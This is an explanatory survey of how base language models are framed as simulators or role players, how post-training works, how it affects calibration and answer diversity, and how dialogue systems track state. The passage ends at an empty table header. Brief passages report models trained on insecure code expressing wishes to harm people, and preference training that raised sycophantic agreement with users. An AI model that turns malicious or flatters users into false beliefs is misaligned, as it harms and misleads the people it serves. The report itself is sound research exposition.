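The distributions are the same with or without a cache, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the software deletes the cache, the model can rebuild it from the transcript, so the cache isn't an extra memory of the user. If someone edits an early line, the software has to recalculate everything after it.

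### Who is speaking?

When a base model writes "Paris" after "Assistant:", it isn't obvious whose answer this is. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from Understanding AI, describes the common view that a base model has no default personality and learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. Several writers have developed this view and differ mainly over what underlies the character in the text.

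"Simulators" (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls GPT-3 a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics. The characters the model produces are simulacra, which can have goals that the simulator lacks. The essay argues that GPT-3 itself is not an agent, a tool or a source of true answers, although it can produce text that functions as any of these. Just as a student's failed exam doesn't reveal a limit in the laws of physics, a wrong answer in one context doesn't show that the model would fail in every other.

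Some critics object that "simulator" suggests a network that replays the process by which people wrote the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply 13 by 17 and write "221 = 13 × 17", but a model that has seen only "221 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. Defenders reply that the simulation is the generation loop, with the text as its changing state, and that the term implies nothing about the calculations inside the network. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, because even a trigram model run in a loop would then count as a poor simulator.

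In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds prefer to describe a dialogue system's behavior as role play. Their best example is a game of twenty questions in which the assistant says it has thought of an object. At the end it names one that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different one. This can happen because the model produced a conversation that several objects could fit, without having settled on any of them.

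The usual complaint about the term "role play" is that it implies an actor with aims of its own, but "Role Play with Large Language Models" rejects that implication. The paper's game of twenty questions doesn't prove that models in general never commit to anything in advance, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selected a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. If a network had settled on an object at the start of the game, regenerating the reply that reveals the object would usually give the same one. An assistant that writes its choice in a hidden note would also be committed to it, as long as the software keeps the note in the context.

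nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asks what the character is like when the role is "helpful AI assistant". When developers first wrote such transcripts, there were no real assistants of this kind in the training text to imitate. The developers specified a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless, and left the rest for the model to fill in. Later models could fill it in from what people had written about earlier ones, including predictions that AI would turn against people.

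Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replies that people also play characters, such as when they improvise on stage or change how they speak in different company, so the emptiness may not be unique to AI. This weakens the contrast with humans but not the point that developers left much of the role unwritten. A reader in the discussion of *the void* objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a much fuller description of its character, so the role may no longer be so empty.

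Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues cite some evidence that it can. In a 2026 experiment, researchers deliberately increased the share of pre-training data describing badly behaved AI, which made the finished assistant behave worse. Because they increased it deliberately, the result doesn't show how much ordinary discussion matters.

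Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which pre-training teaches a network to produce many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" when it explains why humans crave sugar, which makes sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. Their account also explains why training a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people, but not when the requests ask for insecure code. Someone who adds security flaws without being asked is more likely to be malicious than someone who follows an instruction.

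Other behaviour is less human, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited ability to portray the character. That is plausible for spelling, but it makes the account hard to test by behaviour alone, because a defender can count human-like replies as support and explain the others as poor portrayals. The account is also less useful if the character is unstable. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports the impression that assistants' personas have become less coherent as models have improved.

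The strongest evidence that the Assistant character doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation. The user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads meaning a simple probability problem and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. This outcome favours the task the Assistant prefers, even though the message is the user's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect other text the model writes, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences, and they don't claim to know which. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, which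 is the correct prediction for a fair coin.

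## How training turns a base model into a chat assistant

A base model can answer questions if its context looks like a transcript, but it may then write the user's next question as well. Post-training changes the weights so that the most likely continuation of an ordinary question is a suitable reply followed by a stop. Most companies publish little about how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI releases its data and intermediate models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

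### The chat template

Developers first choose a chat template, a fixed format for writing a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. A chat with a single question becomes a marker for the user's turn, the question, an end-of-turn marker and a marker for the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces an end-of-turn marker.

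The markers do the same job as the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" in a prompt for a base model. But a chat model learns what its markers mean during post-training, so it needs the template it was trained with. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes two chat models built from the same base, Mistral-7B. One was trained with a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other with a label for every speaker. Either would perform much worse with the wrong markers. The template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final reply. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this template.

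If the software leaves out the marker for the assistant's turn, the model may add to the user's message instead of answering it. Programmers can also write the first few characters of the reply themselves, such as the opening of a data file, and the model continues from there.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on conversations with good replies, which people or other models have written. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but the program averages it only over the assistant's tokens:

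L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), for every t in the assistant's turns

where N is the number of tokens in those turns. The user's words stay in the context but don't count towards the loss.

Suppose an example contains the question about France, the reply "Paris", a full stop and an end-of-turn marker. If the base model gives the last three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.02, their losses are 1.20, 0.69 and 3.91, which average 1.94. The marker has the largest loss because the base model rarely stops there, so training raises its probability the most.

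Formatting mistakes also affect what the model learns. Raschka's *Why prompt templates matter* explains that a misplaced turn boundary in a training example may teach the model to generate the assistant's marker itself or to continue into another user turn. By convention, the loss excludes the user's words, but Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) question whether this is the best choice.

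The Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million examples in this stage, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses it. About 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and many others cover mathematics or instructions with exact requirements. Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both versions start with SFT on written-out reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that this made the Instruct version better at mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

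### Preference training

An SFT example contains one good reply but no information about how it compares with other acceptable replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates several replies to a prompt and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

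If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a two-point lead it is 88%. The developers then train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | A prompt, and a reply that the model generates |
| E[r(x, y)] | The average reward over prompts and replies |
| π | The current model's distribution over whole replies |
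| π_ref | The same distribution for a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | The KL divergence from π to π_ref, averaged over prompts |
| β | The weight of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model |

The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. If it gives slightly higher scores to longer replies, for example, unlimited training could produce extremely long ones. The best possible solution to the whole problem is

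π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a user asks the model to confirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and only three replies are possible. The reference probabilities and rewards here are invented.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
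| Blunt correction | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Polite correction | 0.30 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Agreement | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A smaller β gives the reward more influence. If people had preferred agreement to a polite correction, the same formula would have made the false answer the most common.

Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, a reply the reference model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when the penalty is strong, reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model already has, whereas good enough SFT examples may add new behaviour.

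Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two replies to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. Substituting the rest into the formula for people's choices gives a loss for each pair:

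L = −log σ(β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

where A is the preferred reply, B is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, methods of this kind take gradient steps directly on the preference data.

The preferences don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred reply and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users, and the rate stayed high afterwards. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. So preference data can have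 effects that its designers did not intend.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Software can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems by comparing them with a known result or running tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks to set the model's reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In a common method called GRPO, the model generates a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose it generates eight answers to 17 × 24, and two are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below it. The usual version also divides these differences by their standard deviation. The program raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers, including any reasoning before the final number,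 and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct, every difference is zero and these answers don't change the model. Olmo 3's developers therefore discarded problems that the model already solved too often.

Nobody has to write out the reasoning for this stage, and it can use much less data than the earlier ones. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes a model use existing ability more reliably.

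### What the product adds around the model

Developers can change the parts of a chat assistant outside the trained network without any further training.

| Component | What it does | How it affects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the assistant's role, tone and rules | The software puts it at the start of the context |
| Tools | Search the web, calculate or run code | The model generates a request, and the software adds the result to the context |
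| Retrieval | Finds documents related to the question | The software adds passages to the context |
| Stored memory | Saves information from earlier chats | The software adds saved notes to a later context |
| Filters | Check messages and replies for prohibited content | A separate program can block or replace the text |

The first four work by changing the context. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The model's answer, in pirate dialect, is none. The model's weights enable it to imitate a pirate, but it does so here because of the system prompt.

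A filter can change what the user sees without affecting the model's output distribution. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites audits of commercial products in which safety filters produced identical refusals and behaved inconsistently across languages. A user therefore can't tell from the text of a refusal alone whether the model generated it.

### What the probabilities mean after training

After post-training, the network still outputs a next-token distribution and continues whatever text it receives. *Extracting alignment data in open models* uses this to recover examples from OLMo 2's fine-tuning data by giving the model only the markers that begin a text and open a user's turn, and letting it generate from there.

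Training changes what the model's probabilities estimate. In a base model, a probability of 0.2 for "Sydney" estimates how often that word follows similar contexts in the training text. After SFT, the probability estimates how often the example replies would continue that way, which is still a prediction about text, but a much narrower kind. But preference training and RLVR don't try to match the frequencies of any text. In the table, the polite correction's probability of 0.94 comes from its reference probability and its reward, so it doesn't mean that 94% of people would write that reply.

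The drift penalty does little to preserve variety. It averages over replies that the new model generates, so replies it stops generating no longer count. If the model dropped replies that made up half of the reference model's probability and rescaled the others, the KL divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69. In pre-training, by contrast, the loss would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to text that occurs in the training data.

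Training a model with rewards for correct answers also pushes it towards certainty. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.7, which matches how often such answers are correct. If the software samples from this distribution, it gives the correct answer 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always gave the more likely answer, it would be correct 70% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 1, although the chance that the answer is correct is still 0.7.

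### Worse predictions of what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well base and post-trained models predict human behaviour. They collected transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key for a real word, such as "seaplane", and another for a made-up word, such as "westscheme". The researchers gave the transcripts to models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and measured the log-probability each model assigned to each human response.

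The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11) for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these are small effects. But the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations.

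Overconfidence can't be the only reason post-trained models predict human responses less well than base models. Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' top choice matched the human response less often than the base models' did. If post-trained models made the same predictions with too much certainty, their top choice would match at least as often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may remove human biases that the base model had learned from text.

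Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed the results by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. However, Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments, predicted people's responses to new tasks better, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Further training therefore makes a model less human-like only if it rewards something other than matching what people do.

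### Fewer different answers

Base models also give more varied answers than post-trained models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended WildChat requests from both Llama-3-8B and its post-trained version, and grouped replies with equivalent meanings. The base model averaged 8.13 groups per request, and the post-trained version averaged 2.58. When asked repeatedly to suggest a summer trip in the United States, a post-trained model often suggests the same destination each time.

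The post-trained model's replies scored much higher for quality, at 7.62 against 1.28, or 5.95 times as high. The scores come from another model trained to predict preferences, so the ratio depends on that model's scale and doesn't measure how many times better the replies were. Post-training also optimises for similar preferences. Still, the difference is large, and some of the base model's variety may come from replies that nobody would want. Wang and colleagues combined diversity and quality better by switching between the two models within a reply. Their best method improved the two together by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that didn't require retraining.

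Liu ran a similar test on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. In ten samples for each question, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers and the instruct version gave 3.58. The instruct version gave the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base version. Lowering the temperature or using nucleus sampling did not make the instruct version's answers more varied.

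This measurement depends heavily on answer length. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens and grouped them by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared, so longer answers can count as different even when they make the same point. On 50 of the questions, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 distinct answers with a 40-token limit to 8.30 with a 200-token limit. At the longer limit, it still gave only one distinct answer to 8% of these questions, while the base model did so for almost none.

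How much variety a model loses also depends on the training recipe. For Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral-7B, the average fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. For Tülu 3, built from Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 9.46 in the base model to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR, so the final model kept almost all of the base model's variety.

Less variety is often an improvement. When asked about eating watermelon seeds, Liu's model answered in all ten samples that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. This repetition doesn't hurt a user who wants the facts, but less variety is a drawback for someone who wants ten story ideas.

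### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Later studies have found the same pattern in many other models.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7 but only 60% of them are correct. Lowering these probabilities slightly would reduce its loss on such text. If the network can easily learn this correction, pre-training should already have made it. To lower the probability of a whole answer, though, the network needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to give that answer before it starts writing.

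The researchers tested this by sampling several replies to each question and grouping those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruct models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The result for step-by-step reasoning fits the explanation, since a model that has to work out an answer can't easily predict it. The full argument is partly conjecture, because the researchers proved only weaker versions of some steps.

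In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruct versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions by stated probability, finding the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

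| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with chat template | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, instruct with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

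Every instruct model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base. The average calibration error rose by 0.158, and most of that increase (0.131) occurred even without the chat template. The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in an answer, presenting it either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improved calibration without any training.

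The base model can also help correct the post-trained model's confidence scores. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the post-trained model write the answer, then used the base model's average probability for the same tokens as the confidence score. On a set of trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.17 to 0.03. On another set, SQuAD, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.30, so a base model's probabilities aren't always well calibrated either.

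Some kinds of further training can improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), SFT improved the calibration of an extremely overconfident starting model, while GRPO made the model more accurate but left nearly all its confidence scores close to 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct by adding another round of SFT after its reinforcement learning. These results make sense because SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. But SFT does not always help. Tan and colleagues found that every post-training stage of Olmo 2 harmed calibration, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the effect of SFT varied widely with the dataset, the measure of confidence and the length of training.

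### Does post-training change only the style?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a strong assistant. Later that year, Lin and colleagues supported the idea with their short prompt for base models and the finding that base and post-trained models mostly choose the same tokens.

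The hypothesis holds up best for format. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which improvements in style levelled off after about 100 examples. But performance on reasoning tasks kept improving with more data, which is hard to explain if post-training teaches only format. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the superficial part of post-training and added it to a base model. This was enough to make the model's replies safe and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully trained model on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA.

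A defender could reply that the knowledge was already there and more training was needed to bring it out. To make such claims testable, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

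For some tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough to reach strong performance. This supports the hypothesis, because a model's weights take up gigabytes. But getting the best results from a model with only pre-training typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter performed equally well. On this measure, most of the model's ability comes from pre-training, and post-training makes that ability far easier to use.

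*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the information in models' internal vectors with the answers the models give. For statements with and without "not", simple classifiers could determine almost without error whether a statement was true from the vectors of every model, base or post-trained. Several base models still answered badly when asked, and post-training fixed this. In another task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The vectors again contained the information, but post-training made the answers worse on average.

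Both results fit the idea that knowledge comes from pre-training, but neither change is a matter of style. Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, and traced the authorship change to early layers and the negation change to middle layers. So post-training had changed more than the final choice of words. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model got better at judging the authorship of newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it now tended to rate the human ones as more likely to be AI-written.

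## How task-built dialogue systems track a conversation, and what language models do instead

Most task-built dialogue systems keep an explicit record of what the user wants, called the dialogue state, and use it to choose each action. Post-training doesn't give a language model a separate place to keep such a record, so a chat assistant has to work out what the user wants from the transcript at every turn.

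### From ELIZA's patterns to GUS's frames

The first famous conversation program had no such record. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program that cuts each message down to a single phrase, scans it for keywords and keeps the keyword with the highest rank. It then tries the rules attached to that keyword in order. A decomposition rule splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds the reply from them. One decomposition rule is

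(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

inserts the third part, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". It would work just as well with a nonsense word in place of "hate".

If a message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. In the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the reply refers to a boyfriend mentioned near the start. This is a kind of memory, but it stores a rearranged sentence rather than a fact the program could act on.

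ELIZA keeps its rules in a script, a data file separate from the program. The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum points out that the user assumes the request has a purpose and credits the program with understanding it lacks, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

The same rules can't help a user get something done. Another of the paper's patterns turns "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Given "I am looking for a table on Friday", the program would reply "How long have you been looking for a table on Friday" and would not record the day.

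Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built GUS in 1977. It recorded such details in frames, which are forms where each slot specifies what kind of value it takes and how to get it, often by asking the user. The program worked through the empty slots, but users didn't have to follow its order. In the published conversation, GUS asks what time the traveller wants to leave, and the traveller replies with the time they must arrive in San Diego. GUS records the reply in a different slot and uses it to suggest a flight.

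### A restaurant booking, one module at a time

Later systems divided this work among modules. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, lists four standard modules: language understanding, state tracking, policy and language generation. Suppose a user writes "I'd like a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre on Friday".

| Module | What it does | Output for this message |
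|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Identifies the task and the details in the user's words | Task: book a restaurant. Food: Italian. Price: cheap. Area: centre. Day: Friday |
| State tracking | Combines these details with what the user said before | The first row of the next table |
| Policy | Chooses the next action from a fixed list | Request the time and the number of people |
| Language generation | Turns the action into a sentence, often from a template | "What time, and for how many people?" |

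State tracking carries information from one message to the next. Here is the dialogue state after each of the user's four messages:

| User's message | Food | Price | Area | Day | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre on Friday" | Italian | cheap | centre | Friday | empty | empty |
| "Four of us, at seven" | Italian | cheap | centre | Friday | 19:00 | 4 |
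| "Sorry, could we make it Saturday?" | Italian | cheap | centre | Saturday | 19:00 | 4 |
| "Yes, eight is fine" | Italian | cheap | centre | Saturday | 20:00 | 4 |

The second message completes the form, so the system can query its database for cheap Italian restaurants in the centre with a free table for four on Friday at 19:00. It finds one, and the policy selects the next action, which is to offer the restaurant and ask for confirmation. The user instead asks for Saturday. The understanding module outputs only "day: Saturday", and the tracker replaces "Friday" and leaves the other slots unchanged.

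The system now repeats the query with the new day. The restaurant is full at 19:00 but has a table at 20:00, so the policy offers 20:00. The tracker also needs a record of the system's last action to interpret the user's "Yes", because the word means something different after "Shall I book it?" than after "Shall I look in another area?" Once the tracker has added the time to the state, the policy makes the booking, and the generation module fills in a template with the restaurant, day and time.

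This tracker treats every detail as certain, which is risky when a speech recogniser may have misheard the user. In the 2000s, researchers including Jason Williams and Steve Young therefore modelled conversations as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the user's goal is hidden, and after each message the system updates a probability for every possible goal, much like the belief states described earlier for hidden Markov models. The update also accounts for the system's last action and the chance that the user has changed their mind. Suppose Saturday and Sunday are equally likely at first and the user's goal stays the same. If the recogniser outputs "Saturday" 70% of the time when the user wants Saturday and 20% of the time when the user wants Sunday, hearing "Saturday" once raises its probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. If the system then asks the user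 to confirm Saturday and hears "yes", which is nine times as likely if the user wants Saturday, the probability rises to 97%. Developers choose the policy that maximises expected reward, so the system asks again when the expected penalty for a wrong booking is greater than the penalty for an extra question.

### What the explicit state secures, and where it breaks

An explicit state makes errors easier to find. If the system books the wrong day, a developer can read the state after each message and see whether the understanding module misread "Saturday" or the tracker failed to store it. Overwriting old values also prevents some errors, because the database query can't use "Friday" by mistake once "Saturday" has replaced it in the state.

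The system can take only the actions on its fixed list, so it can't promise a free dessert unless someone has written that action. It also applies a rule such as "take a deposit for parties of more than eight" every time the condition holds. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues, 2025) names the ability to attach business rules to each kind of request as one of the main strengths of this design.

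The same limits make the system brittle. If the user asks whether there is room for a pram, the form has no slot for the answer. A request such as "Saturday if we can sit outside, otherwise Friday" is even harder, because each slot holds only one value and the user has given two, with a condition. According to Zhang, two of the main difficulties for systems trained on a fixed set of conversations are unfamiliar wording and values, and businesses' demands for new functions.

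Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the understanding module outputs "Sunday" when the user wrote "Saturday", even a perfect tracker stores the wrong day and even a perfect policy books it. If understanding, tracking and policy were each right 95% of the time, independently, all three would be right for 86% of messages, and a four-message booking would go through without an error only 54% of the time. Users can correct some of these errors, which is why systems ask for confirmation before they book.

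To add a new domain, such as hotels or trains, developers traditionally collected conversations about it and had people label the intent and the dialogue state at every turn. *PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper approach in which the tracker reads a written description of each service's slots. The paper tests its own system on SGD, a collection in which 77% of the test conversations involve a service that doesn't appear in the training data.

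### A language model acting on the transcript

A general-purpose language model doesn't need a slot for prams. Developers give it the restaurant's rules, descriptions of the tools it can call and the conversation so far, and it generates either a reply or a tool call. The booking call contains much the same information as the last row of the state table. In Bolshinsky and colleagues' comparison with the older design, a model that generates a weather request with "Boston" and "tomorrow" filled in has in effect identified an intent and filled two slots. Unlike the older design, the model works out the values from the transcript each time it needs them. When the user switches from Friday to Saturday, both days stay in the context.

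*Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023), by Vojtěch Hudeček and Ondřej Dušek, tested language models on standard booking tasks. According to Bolshinsky and colleagues' summary, these early models tracked slots and values less accurately than specialised systems and sometimes mixed up dates or names. They still often brought the conversation to a successful end, especially when hints or tools gave them correct information.

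Language models improved quickly at simple tracking. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, told models about three people in a line who swap places up to ten times, then asked where one stood relative to another. GPT-3.5 scored close to chance after two swaps, while GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps from one to ten. Llama3-70B was also near chance after two swaps when it answered directly, but scored between 72% and 90% when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning puts the intermediate positions into the context, so the model in effect keeps its own record of the state.

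In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear classifiers to test what information the models' internal vectors contained at different points in task conversations. At the last position before the model writes its database query, the classifiers could identify fairly reliably which slots the user had filled. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed slots and false detections, was 0.75 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

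The values themselves were mostly found in the vectors at the words where the user stated them. Dokme and Heck tested 3,255 cases in which the user had given a value three turns earlier. The classifiers identified the exact value 96% to 99% of the time from the vectors at those words, but only 18% to 31% of the time from the vector at the position where the model was about to act.

The first figure is partly a consequence of the causal mask, which stops later words from changing the vectors at "Friday". A network could still gather all the current values at the point where it acts, as a state tracker does, but these models mostly didn't. When the researchers added the name of the slot to the context, however, the classifiers could read the value at that position 62% to 94% of the time. The models seem to retrieve a value once they reach the slot it belongs to.

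### When the user changes a value

When a user changes their mind, classifiers can still read the old value at the position where the user stated it. In 304 such cases, they picked the old value over the new one there 87% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the position where the model acts, classifiers could barely tell which of two values was current. They were right 51% to 59% of the time on specially constructed pairs of conversations.

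The larger models did better than this suggests. The two conversations in each pair contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue that showed which value applied. Llama-70B favoured the right value in both conversations for 72% of the pairs, and Qwen-7B did so for 3%. So the larger models must use information that the classifiers couldn't find about which value is current.

Dokme and Heck tested whether old values affect what a model does by blocking attention to the words where the user had stated a value. If that value was still current, blocking attention to those words reduced its log-probability relative to the alternative by 14.66 on average. If the user had since replaced it, the average reduction was 6.31, which is smaller but still large. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the original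 mention of the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

This influence caused mistakes. Qwen-7B wrote 28 queries with an outdated value, and hiding the old mention fixed 17 of them. Llama-8B wrote 121 such queries, and the same change fixed 47. Hiding unrelated text fixed only 7% to 11%. In other errors, unrelated to old values, the model left a constraint out of its query. In some of these cases, the vectors showed that the slot was active and the model didn't favour a wrong value. For Qwen-7B, adding just the slot's name to the query fixed 93% of these cases.

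Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller that edits a model's query before it reaches the database. If the classifier gives a missing slot a probability above 0.7, the controller adds the slot. If the classifier gives a slot in the query a probability below 0.5, the controller removes the slot unless the user's words still support it. The controller uses fixed rules to extract the slot values from the user's latest statements. The table gives averages for five models with 1,000 simulated users each.

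| Method | Exactly correct queries | Task success | Correct queries left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
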